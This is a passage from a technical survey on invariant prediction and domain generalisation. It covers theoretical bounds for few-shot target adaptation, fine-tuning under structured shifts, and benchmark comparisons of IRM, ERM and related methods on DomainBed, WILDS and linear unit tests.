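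Suppose d = 50, n_Q = 100 and K = 8, with unlimited source data and all constants set to 1. Target-only regression then has an excess risk of about d/n_Q = 0.5, while the term for selecting among the K candidates, (log K)/n_Q, is about 0.02. If the best candidate has an excess risk of 0.01 and the others are worse by clearly more than 0.03, the procedure achieves 0.01. Target-only regression would need 5,000 labelled examples to match that. If all 2⁵⁰ subsets were candidates, (log K)/n_Q would be 0.35, so nearly all of the benefit would depend on step 2 discarding most of them.

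Kostin and colleagues also prove that gaps of order 1/n_Q are necessary when there are two candidates, even with infinite source data. In their construction, the input takes one of two values with equal probability. One candidate predicts √Δ at the first value and 0 at the second, and the other does the reverse. Each of two possible targets matches one candidate exactly, and the source data are the same whichever is the true target. For Δ = 0.01, the learner has to work out which input value has positive labels 55% of the time instead of 50%. With ten target examples, any algorithm has an excess risk of at least Δ/8 with probability at least 3/8 for one of the two targets.

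The upper and lower bounds match when there are few candidates. For larger collections, it is an open question whether the log K factor is necessary.

When the gap in risk between two candidates is too small to detect, choosing the worse one does little harm. If the two best candidates in the worked example have excess risks of 0.01 and 0.02, the learner may not be able to tell which is better, but both risks are far below 0.5. The lower bound rules out reliably gaining the last 0.01 but still allows a large improvement over target-only regression.

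The upper bound has several conditions:

- **Source size.** r(n_P) is usually of order √(ε_max·λ·(d + log K)/n_P), where ε_max is the largest excess risk among the candidates. In the worked example with ε_max = λ = 1, keeping this below 0.02 takes about 130,000 source examples.
- **Covariate shift.** λ is the largest factor by which the mean square of the inputs in any direction is greater in the target than in the source. If λ is 10 instead of 1, n_P has to be ten times as large.
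- **Target size.** n_Q must be at least of order d log d, which is about 200 for d = 50. The worked example therefore falls short unless the constant is about ½ or less.
- **Regularity.** Inputs and labels must be bounded, and the inputs must vary in every direction in both source and target. The constants also grow with the length of the input vector, which itself tends to grow with d.

Kostin and colleagues call this few-shot learning because the required n_Q doesn't depend on how small ε* is, though that number is still more than one labelled example per input dimension.

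Large shifts make the choice easier. When the target differs from the source by an additive shift of strength t in a linear causal model, the risk of an invariant subset doesn't change, while the risk of almost any other subset grows like t². The procedure then needs on the order of log K/t² target examples to reject the unstable candidates, subject to the minimum above. In simulations of the four-input example, the procedure did worst at medium shifts, where it couldn't reliably reject the unstable candidates with n_Q = 4. Longer candidate lists made the result worse, but the problem was much smaller with n_Q = 8.

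### Experiments with real data

Kostin and colleagues ran three experiments on real data and reported the errors only in plots. The first used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a controllable lamp, polarising filters and light sensors. The models predicted one sensor's reading, using 10,000 examples from each of three source environments, and the target environment was a new intervention. On 6,000 held-out target examples, averaged over 50 runs, the source-trained regression had the highest error, followed by anchor regression, which protects against additive shifts of limited size, and then the intersection from Invariant Causal Prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few target labels and beat simple selection with more.

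The second experiment predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, using 5 to 60 target labels. Invariant Causal Prediction rejected every subset of the nine genes, probably because of hidden confounders, so all 512 became candidates. The experiment therefore tests the selection procedure rather than causal knowledge.

The third experiment predicted the lamp's brightness from photographs, using 512 features from CLIP, a pretrained image network. The 21 candidates came from training with ERM, IRM and GroupDRO on each of the seven combinations of three source environments. Trained on all the sources, the three methods gave very similar models with high target error. Simple selection sometimes did worse than training on the target alone, while the new procedure moved from the best candidate to the target-trained model as labels accumulated. This experiment had only five runs, though,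 and in all three experiments Kostin and colleagues set the procedure's constants by a rule of thumb that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Fitting only what changed

A learner can use target labels for more than choosing between trained predictors. If an invariant predictor is correct along most input directions, the learner could keep it along those directions and use the labels to fit only the rest.

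Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, analyse this approach for linear models in which the label causes the inputs. In one of their settings, the label's effect on the inputs varies between environments only along r directions. The learner first uses the source data to fit a predictor that ignores those directions, much as ISR-Mean does. The best predictor for the target differs from this one only within a subspace of r dimensions (r + 1 if the learner has no unlabelled target data), so the learner has to estimate only that many coefficients from the target labels.

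The excess risk is then of order r/n_Q, plus terms of order d divided by the source sample sizes. Without unlabelled target data, no method can improve on r/n_Q by more than a constant factor. For d = 100, r = 4 and n_Q = 100, r/n_Q is 0.04, while d/n_Q is 1. The number of labels can therefore be far below d, which the theorem from Kostin and colleagues doesn't allow. But Ha and Chen assume much more about the shift. They require at least r + 1 source environments, and the target must differ from these along directions in which they already differ from each other.

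In a simulation with these values of d, r and n_Q, fine-tuning reduced the invariant predictor's excess risk from 0.84 to 0.15. Regression on 2,500 target examples had an excess risk of 0.09. When the shift came from hidden confounders instead, the same fine-tuning method had an excess risk of 54.6, compared with 0.28 for the method designed for that type of shift.

Since the type of shift is usually unknown, Ha and Chen fine-tune from several starting points and keep the model with the lowest error on separate target validation data. They call this MASFT. Its guarantee includes the slow √(log K/n) term, where n is now the number of validation examples. The table gives mean squared errors on real data. The food tasks predict moisture or dry matter from near-infrared spectra.

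| Task | IRM | Target-only regression | MASFT | Target-only, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light tunnel, additive shift | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Light tunnel, changed link between sensors | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| Light tunnel, strong sensor intervention | 0.113 | 0.066 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| Corn, new spectrometer | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Mango, new variety | 1.274 | 0.652 | 0.642 | 0.535 |

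MASFT had a lower error than target-only regression in every row, but it also used more labels. In the light tunnel, both methods trained on 40 target examples, and MASFT used another 40 for validation. For mangoes, MASFT used 120 validation labels on top of 60 training labels, so its 0.01 lower error is not evidence that the source data helped. The corn result is more convincing, because MASFT used 36 labels in total and matched a regression trained on 56.

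### Features that are only roughly invariant

The guarantee from Kostin and colleagues depends only on the candidates' target risks, so a subset whose relation to the label changes slightly can still be a good candidate. *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features* (Zhong, Pan and Lei, 2024) builds approximate invariance into its model. The label is a weighted sum of features plus noise, and each environment draws its own weights at random. The weights of content features vary little around a fixed average, while those of environmental features average zero and can vary much more. A strictly invariant feature is a content feature whose weight doesn't vary at all.

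Suppose a feature has variance 1, is uncorrelated with the others, and has a weight that averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A method that requires strict invariance would drop it, adding 1.01 to the expected risk. Using the average weight adds only 0.01. Fitting the weight to 100 target examples with noise variance 1 also adds about 0.01, so target labels barely help with this feature. They help much more with an environmental feature whose weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, because ignoring that feature adds 0.25.

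Zhong and colleagues' learning procedure has two stages. The first learns a small set of features from all the source environments but learns separate final weights for each, whereas IRM requires the same final weights to be optimal in every environment. The second fine-tunes both the features and the weights on the target. Earlier bounds for this kind of learning included an error term from the source stage that fine-tuning couldn't reduce, and their bound removes it. They conclude that the first stage should learn the approximately shared features as well as the strictly invariant ones.

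The model also assumes that the target draws its weights from the same distribution as the sources. For the feature with average weight 1, a weight of −1 would be 20 standard deviations below the mean, so the model practically rules out a content feature whose weight changes sign in the target.

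## Do invariant methods beat ordinary training in practice?

On most standard benchmarks, invariant methods do about as well as ERM when researchers tune both with equal care. They beat ERM most clearly on data where a strong correlation weakens or reverses after training, but even there the result depends on the choice of penalty weight.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets. Earlier studies had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules, so their results were hard to compare. DomainBed trains each method on all but one of a dataset's environments, tests it on the remaining one, and averages the results over the choice of test environment. It tries 20 random settings of each method's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. With nine methods and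 three repetitions, the study trained 45,900 networks.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of picking one of the 20 settings: by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, on a training environment left out of training, or on held-out images from the target. Target images aren't available for tuning in practice, but the third method shows what better tuning could achieve.

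| Data used to choose settings | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A left-out training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Target environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any of the three model-selection rules. They credit ERM's strong results to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning.

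Most of IRM's one-point average deficit in the first row comes from DomainNet, a dataset of drawings, paintings and photographs, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. Without DomainNet, the gap would be about 0.2 points. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%.

Later studies usually leave out the two handwritten-digit datasets. On the remaining five, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports average accuracies of 63.3% for ERM and 61.6% for IRM. It also notes that these datasets have only four or six environments each, too few to compare methods' worst-case performance. DomainBed therefore measures average accuracy, while most of the theory for invariant predictors concerns the largest risk.

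### Results from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Yu, Li and colleagues concluded in *ODP-Bench* that no algorithm had yet shown a significant improvement over ERM.

Some reported gains shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. IB-ERM, which adds an information-bottleneck penalty to ERM, had a published accuracy of 56.4% on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, compared with the usual 46.1% for ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both and got 50.3% for IB-ERM and 49.0% for ERM, reducing the lead from about ten points to about one. On OfficeHome, IB-ERM did worse than ERM, at 65.6% against 67.1%.

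*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, and covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It compares ERM with eight specialised methods across 7,402 trained networks, with settings chosen on the training environments. It describes the gains over ERM as marginal. That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method reached 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but not the diagnosis of motor faults, where the figures were 78.2% and 69.9%. The best method in both cases was MOOSA, which trains the network on extra tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, so its success is not evidence for invariance penalties.

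WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, including medical images, satellite images and text. In its iWildCam dataset, a model has to recognise 182 animal species in pictures from new camera traps. The usual score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every species equal weight. In November 2026, *Proposal2Adapter* reported that ERM scored 35.2 when it started from the pretrained network CLIP. Its own method reached 39.2 by adapting the network to a few examples from the new camera, which ERM didn't use.

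Matching features across cameras can reduce performance. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) applied CORAL, which aligns feature covariances, to DINOv3, a large pretrained network. The penalty weight made little difference on satellite images, but on iWildCam a weight of 1.0 sharply lowered the score, to 24.6, possibly because the cameras don't all share the same useful cues. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) raises this concern about iWildCam.

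### Large pretrained models

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of examples to match images with captions. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, fine-tuned a CLIP model on five DomainBed datasets with various methods. They split the test images by how closely the pretrained model already matched each image to its correct label. The CLIPood method keeps the weights and outputs close to those of the pretrained model.

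| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| No fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Averaging weights during training | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training on the target as well | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

ERM did worse than leaving the model alone, probably because fine-tuning destroyed useful features, and CORAL didn't help. The best methods preserved what the model had learned in pretraining. (Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings, so this comparison is less even than DomainBed's.)

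Poorly matched images are harder for every model, including one trained on the target. But the gap between that model and CLIPood also grows, from 6 points to 19. Much of the increase comes from TerraIncognita. Without it, the gap grows from 0.4 to 7.6 points.

Pretraining can also leave little room for improvement. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained by ERM on CLIP features reached 96.7% accuracy on PACS, which includes sketches. Giving the classifier information about the environment added only 0.1 percentage points.

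If a model saw many sketches in pretraining, a high score on sketches doesn't show that it can handle an unfamiliar style. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warned that DomainBed has no rule on pretrained weights and that test data could leak in. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much this matters (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They started with 200 million captioned web images, at least 7.9% of which were renditions such as sketches and paintings. They then used a classifier to select 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on them from scratch.

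| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random web images | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

The last row is the most informative, because the amount of data is the same and accuracy on natural images barely changes. Renditions in the training set therefore account for nearly half of the accuracy on renditions. An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from the web data and found that CLIP still did well, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

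Some real generalisation remains, since 22% is far above chance with hundreds of classes. The experiment doesn't test invariant methods, and it covers only one pair of styles and one fairly small network, although the relative loss was similar from 4 million to 57 million images. Comparing two methods that start from the same pretrained network is still fair, but neither score reliably measures performance in an unseen environment.

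### Choosing the penalty weight without target data

Every invariance penalty has a weight that must be chosen, and the natural data for choosing it, held-out data from the training environments, can favour a spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour scores 85% on this data and one that uses only the digit scores at most 75%, but the colour classifier fails in the target environment. Using accuracy in the worst training environment doesn't help, because colour still scores 80% there. Leaving out one training environment at a time also fails, since colour predicts well in both.

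By Hoeffding's inequality, about 33,000 validation images are enough to estimate the accuracy of 20 settings to within one percentage point, with 95% probability. But these are accuracies in the training environments. When the setting that does best there is the wrong choice for a new environment, more validation data makes it more likely to be chosen.

Holding out whole environments is better in principle, but the sample is then only a handful of environments. Suppose the difference between two settings varies across environments with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three training environments, the average difference has a standard error of 2.9 points, however many images each environment contains. Reducing that error to half a point would require 100 environments. Holding one out also leaves fewer for training, which matters when a method needs a minimum number of environments to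 identify the spurious features.

Validation on the training environments sometimes works. Ahuja and colleagues tuned IRM this way in their Colored MNIST experiments, and it clearly beat ERM with enough data. But the choice of validation data can matter a lot. In DomainBed's results for the same task, IRM's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2% when its settings were chosen using target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings.

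Unlabelled target images might help if we could use them to predict which model will be most accurate. Yu and colleagues tested ten ways of doing this on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most worked well when the shift was an artificial corruption such as added noise, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

### Small linear tests

Large benchmarks make it hard to see why a method fails. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, therefore designed three small problems with five core and five spurious features:

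- **Causes and effects.** The label is a linear function of its causes plus noise, and the spurious features are its effects.
- **Cows and camels.** The animal features determine the label exactly, but their values are 100 times smaller than those of the background features, which match the label 95% to 99% of the time.
- **Small margin.** The core features separate the classes by a small, stable distance. The spurious features separate them by a larger distance, in a direction that changes between environments.

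Each problem also has a version in which a random rotation mixes the features. Each of the three training environments has 10,000 examples, and in the test data the spurious features are shuffled so that they carry no information. The table shows test error on the unrotated problems, averaged over the environments. ANDMask updates a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in most environments. The last column is for ERM trained on data with the spurious features already shuffled.

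| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | ANDMask | Shuffled spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Cows and camels (error rate) | 42% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Small margin (error rate) | 48% | 49% | 34% | 0% |

IRMv1 came close to the best possible result only on the first problem. Aubin and colleagues then varied the number of environments from two to ten. On the small-margin problem, IRMv1 and ANDMask became nearly optimal at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features. That number matches the threshold for linear IRM. Rotating the features made ANDMask fail but didn't affect IRMv1. On the cows-and-camels problem, ERM remained better than both.

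### Do large differences between training environments help ERM?

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, suggest that ERM does well when its training environments differ strongly from each other. Their main theorem concerns the share of training environments in which a learned predictor is at least ε away from the true labelling rule. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this share is at most

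1 − σ + √(log(1/δ)/(2E)), where σ = (α + log 2)/log(E − 1).

Here α is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between any two environments, and α cannot exceed log((E − 1)/2).

The theorem can't be right as printed, because it covers any predictor in the class. With E = 101, α = log 50 and δ = 0.05, σ equals 1 and the bound is 12%. But if every environment has the same labelling rule, a predictor that always gives the opposite label is wrong in all of them, which contradicts the bound. The bound also doesn't measure the benefit of shift. Because α is only an upper limit, 101 identical environments satisfy the condition with α = log 50 and get the same 12%.

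The formula closely resembles Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on error. Fano's inequality can show that environments must differ for a learner to tell their labelling rules apart, but it can't show that ERM will succeed when the environments differ.

The experiments have a simpler explanation, which is that the non-causal variable is noisier on average in the larger set of environments. In Zheng and Teng's regression example, X₁ causes Y, which has noise of variance 1, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance c. They compare three environments with c from 1 to 3 against thirty with c from 1 to 30, and ERM gets closer to the invariant predictor with thirty. A direct calculation gives ERM's weight on X₁, as a fraction of its correct value, as c̄/(1 + c̄), where c̄ is the average of c. This is 0.67 for the three environments and 0.94 for the thirty. A single environment with c = 15.5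 would also give 0.94, so the improvement doesn't depend on differences between environments.

The Colored MNIST experiment has the same problem. In the weak-shift case, colour mismatches the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. In the strong-shift case, the rates are 10% and 50%. The table gives accuracy in an unseen environment where the mismatch rate is 90%.

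| Method | Weak shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Trained on grey images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The average mismatch between colour and label is 15% with the weak shift and 30% with the strong one. Labels disagree with the digit 25% of the time, so colour is a better predictor than the digit only under the weak shift. Two training environments with a 30% mismatch each would separate the two explanations, but Zheng and Teng didn't include this comparison. They acknowledge that their theorems ignore sample size and model complexity and that they used only synthetic data.

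The strong shift helped IRM more than ERM. Swapping the colours of the unseen images changed accuracy by 27 points for ERM but only 10 for IRM, so IRM relied less on colour. ERM still had the higher average accuracy over the 10%, 50% and 90% environments (64.0% against 62.1%), because colour is useful in the 10% environment.

### Telling the explanations apart

If invariant methods underperform because they have too few training environments, adding more should help with everything else unchanged, as it did for IRMv1 on the small-margin problem. The new environments must also be of the right kind. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When that environment had the usual colour correlation, accuracy in the reversed environment stayed very low. When it had a reversed correlation, that accuracy came much closer to accuracy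 in the other environments. A simple shortage of environments can't easily explain the results on iWildCam, which has more than 200 training cameras.

If an invariant method fails because it has too few samples, more data from the same environments should be enough to fix it. This happened in the anti-causal experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, where IRM improved greatly with more images and ERM barely did. The linear tests have 30,000 examples and only ten features, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the failures there.

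One sign that interpolation is the problem is that an invariant method's advantage disappears as the model grows large enough to fit every training label, as in the simulation by Wald and colleagues. Another is a training penalty close to zero, which one study of distribution extrapolation found for IRMv1 on a large image network. Interpolation doesn't explain the causes-and-effects results, because linear models with ten features can't fit 30,000 noisy labels exactly. We can't tell from DomainBed's accuracies alone how much interpolation matters there.

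The cows and camels example is the best evidence of optimisation failure. The animal features predict the label perfectly, so a classifier that uses them has the lowest possible training and test error. Training finds this classifier only when the background carries no information, because using the tiny animal features takes very large weights. Neither more environments nor a better rule for choosing λ would fix that. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) reports a related weakness in IRMv1. Small changes to the best regression weights can make it unstable and leave it worse than ERM.

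*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) separates correlation shift, where a spurious correlation changes, from diversity shift, where the inputs are of a new kind but the process that generates the data is the same. Invariance penalties target correlation shift, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset in which the environment changes the relation between image and label. Choosing settings on target data gives IRM a large lead on Colored MNIST but leaves it behind on the other six datasets combined. This suggests that poor tuning is not the main problem, since choosing settings this way should otherwise help IRM on every dataset.

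An invariant predictor can work as intended and still be less accurate than ERM if the core features predict the label only weakly. One way to check for this is to train a model on the core features alone. In Zheng and Teng's experiment with the strong shift, a model trained on grey images scored about 65% in every test environment. ERM beat it by 12 points where colour matched the label 90% of the time and lost by 15 where colour was reversed. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, describe this as a tradeoff between stability and average performance, in which the right balance depends on how much one fears a large shift. Training on the core features alone is rarely possible for natural images, because nobody knows exactly which features are core.

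A method can also enforce the wrong kind of invariance. Methods that match the overall distribution of features may align backgrounds instead of objects, and *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that some adaptation methods did worse than ERM on data with spurious correlations. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a method that chooses the type of invariance from the data reached 45.2% on a version of Colored MNIST with 5,000 images per environment. ERM reached 27.2% and IRM scored lower still, so all three did worse than guessing between the two classes.

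### Where invariant methods win

Invariant methods beat ordinary training most reliably on problems that match their assumptions. IRMv1 solves the small-margin problem once there are about six environments. Wang, Si and colleagues ran the projection method ISR-Mean on the same family of tests, and it needs about as many. EILLS beats pooled regression in simulations where the inputs are meaningful variables and some are effects of the label.

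On image data, invariant methods improve most on ordinary training when the environment labels identify the spurious attribute, as they did for ISR-Cov on Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM when the training environments differ enough or when IRM is tuned on data from the target environment.

There is also some evidence from more natural data. One of the methods that Dong and colleagues tested, JAT, trains a network to produce features from which a second network can't predict the environment. It beat ERM on average in all ten combinations of dataset and input type, by between 0.5 and 4.1 points. Its largest gains were on kitchen videos, where the environments are different kitchens. On motor faults it gained only one point, reaching 70.9%, while a model trained on the target reached 99.9%.
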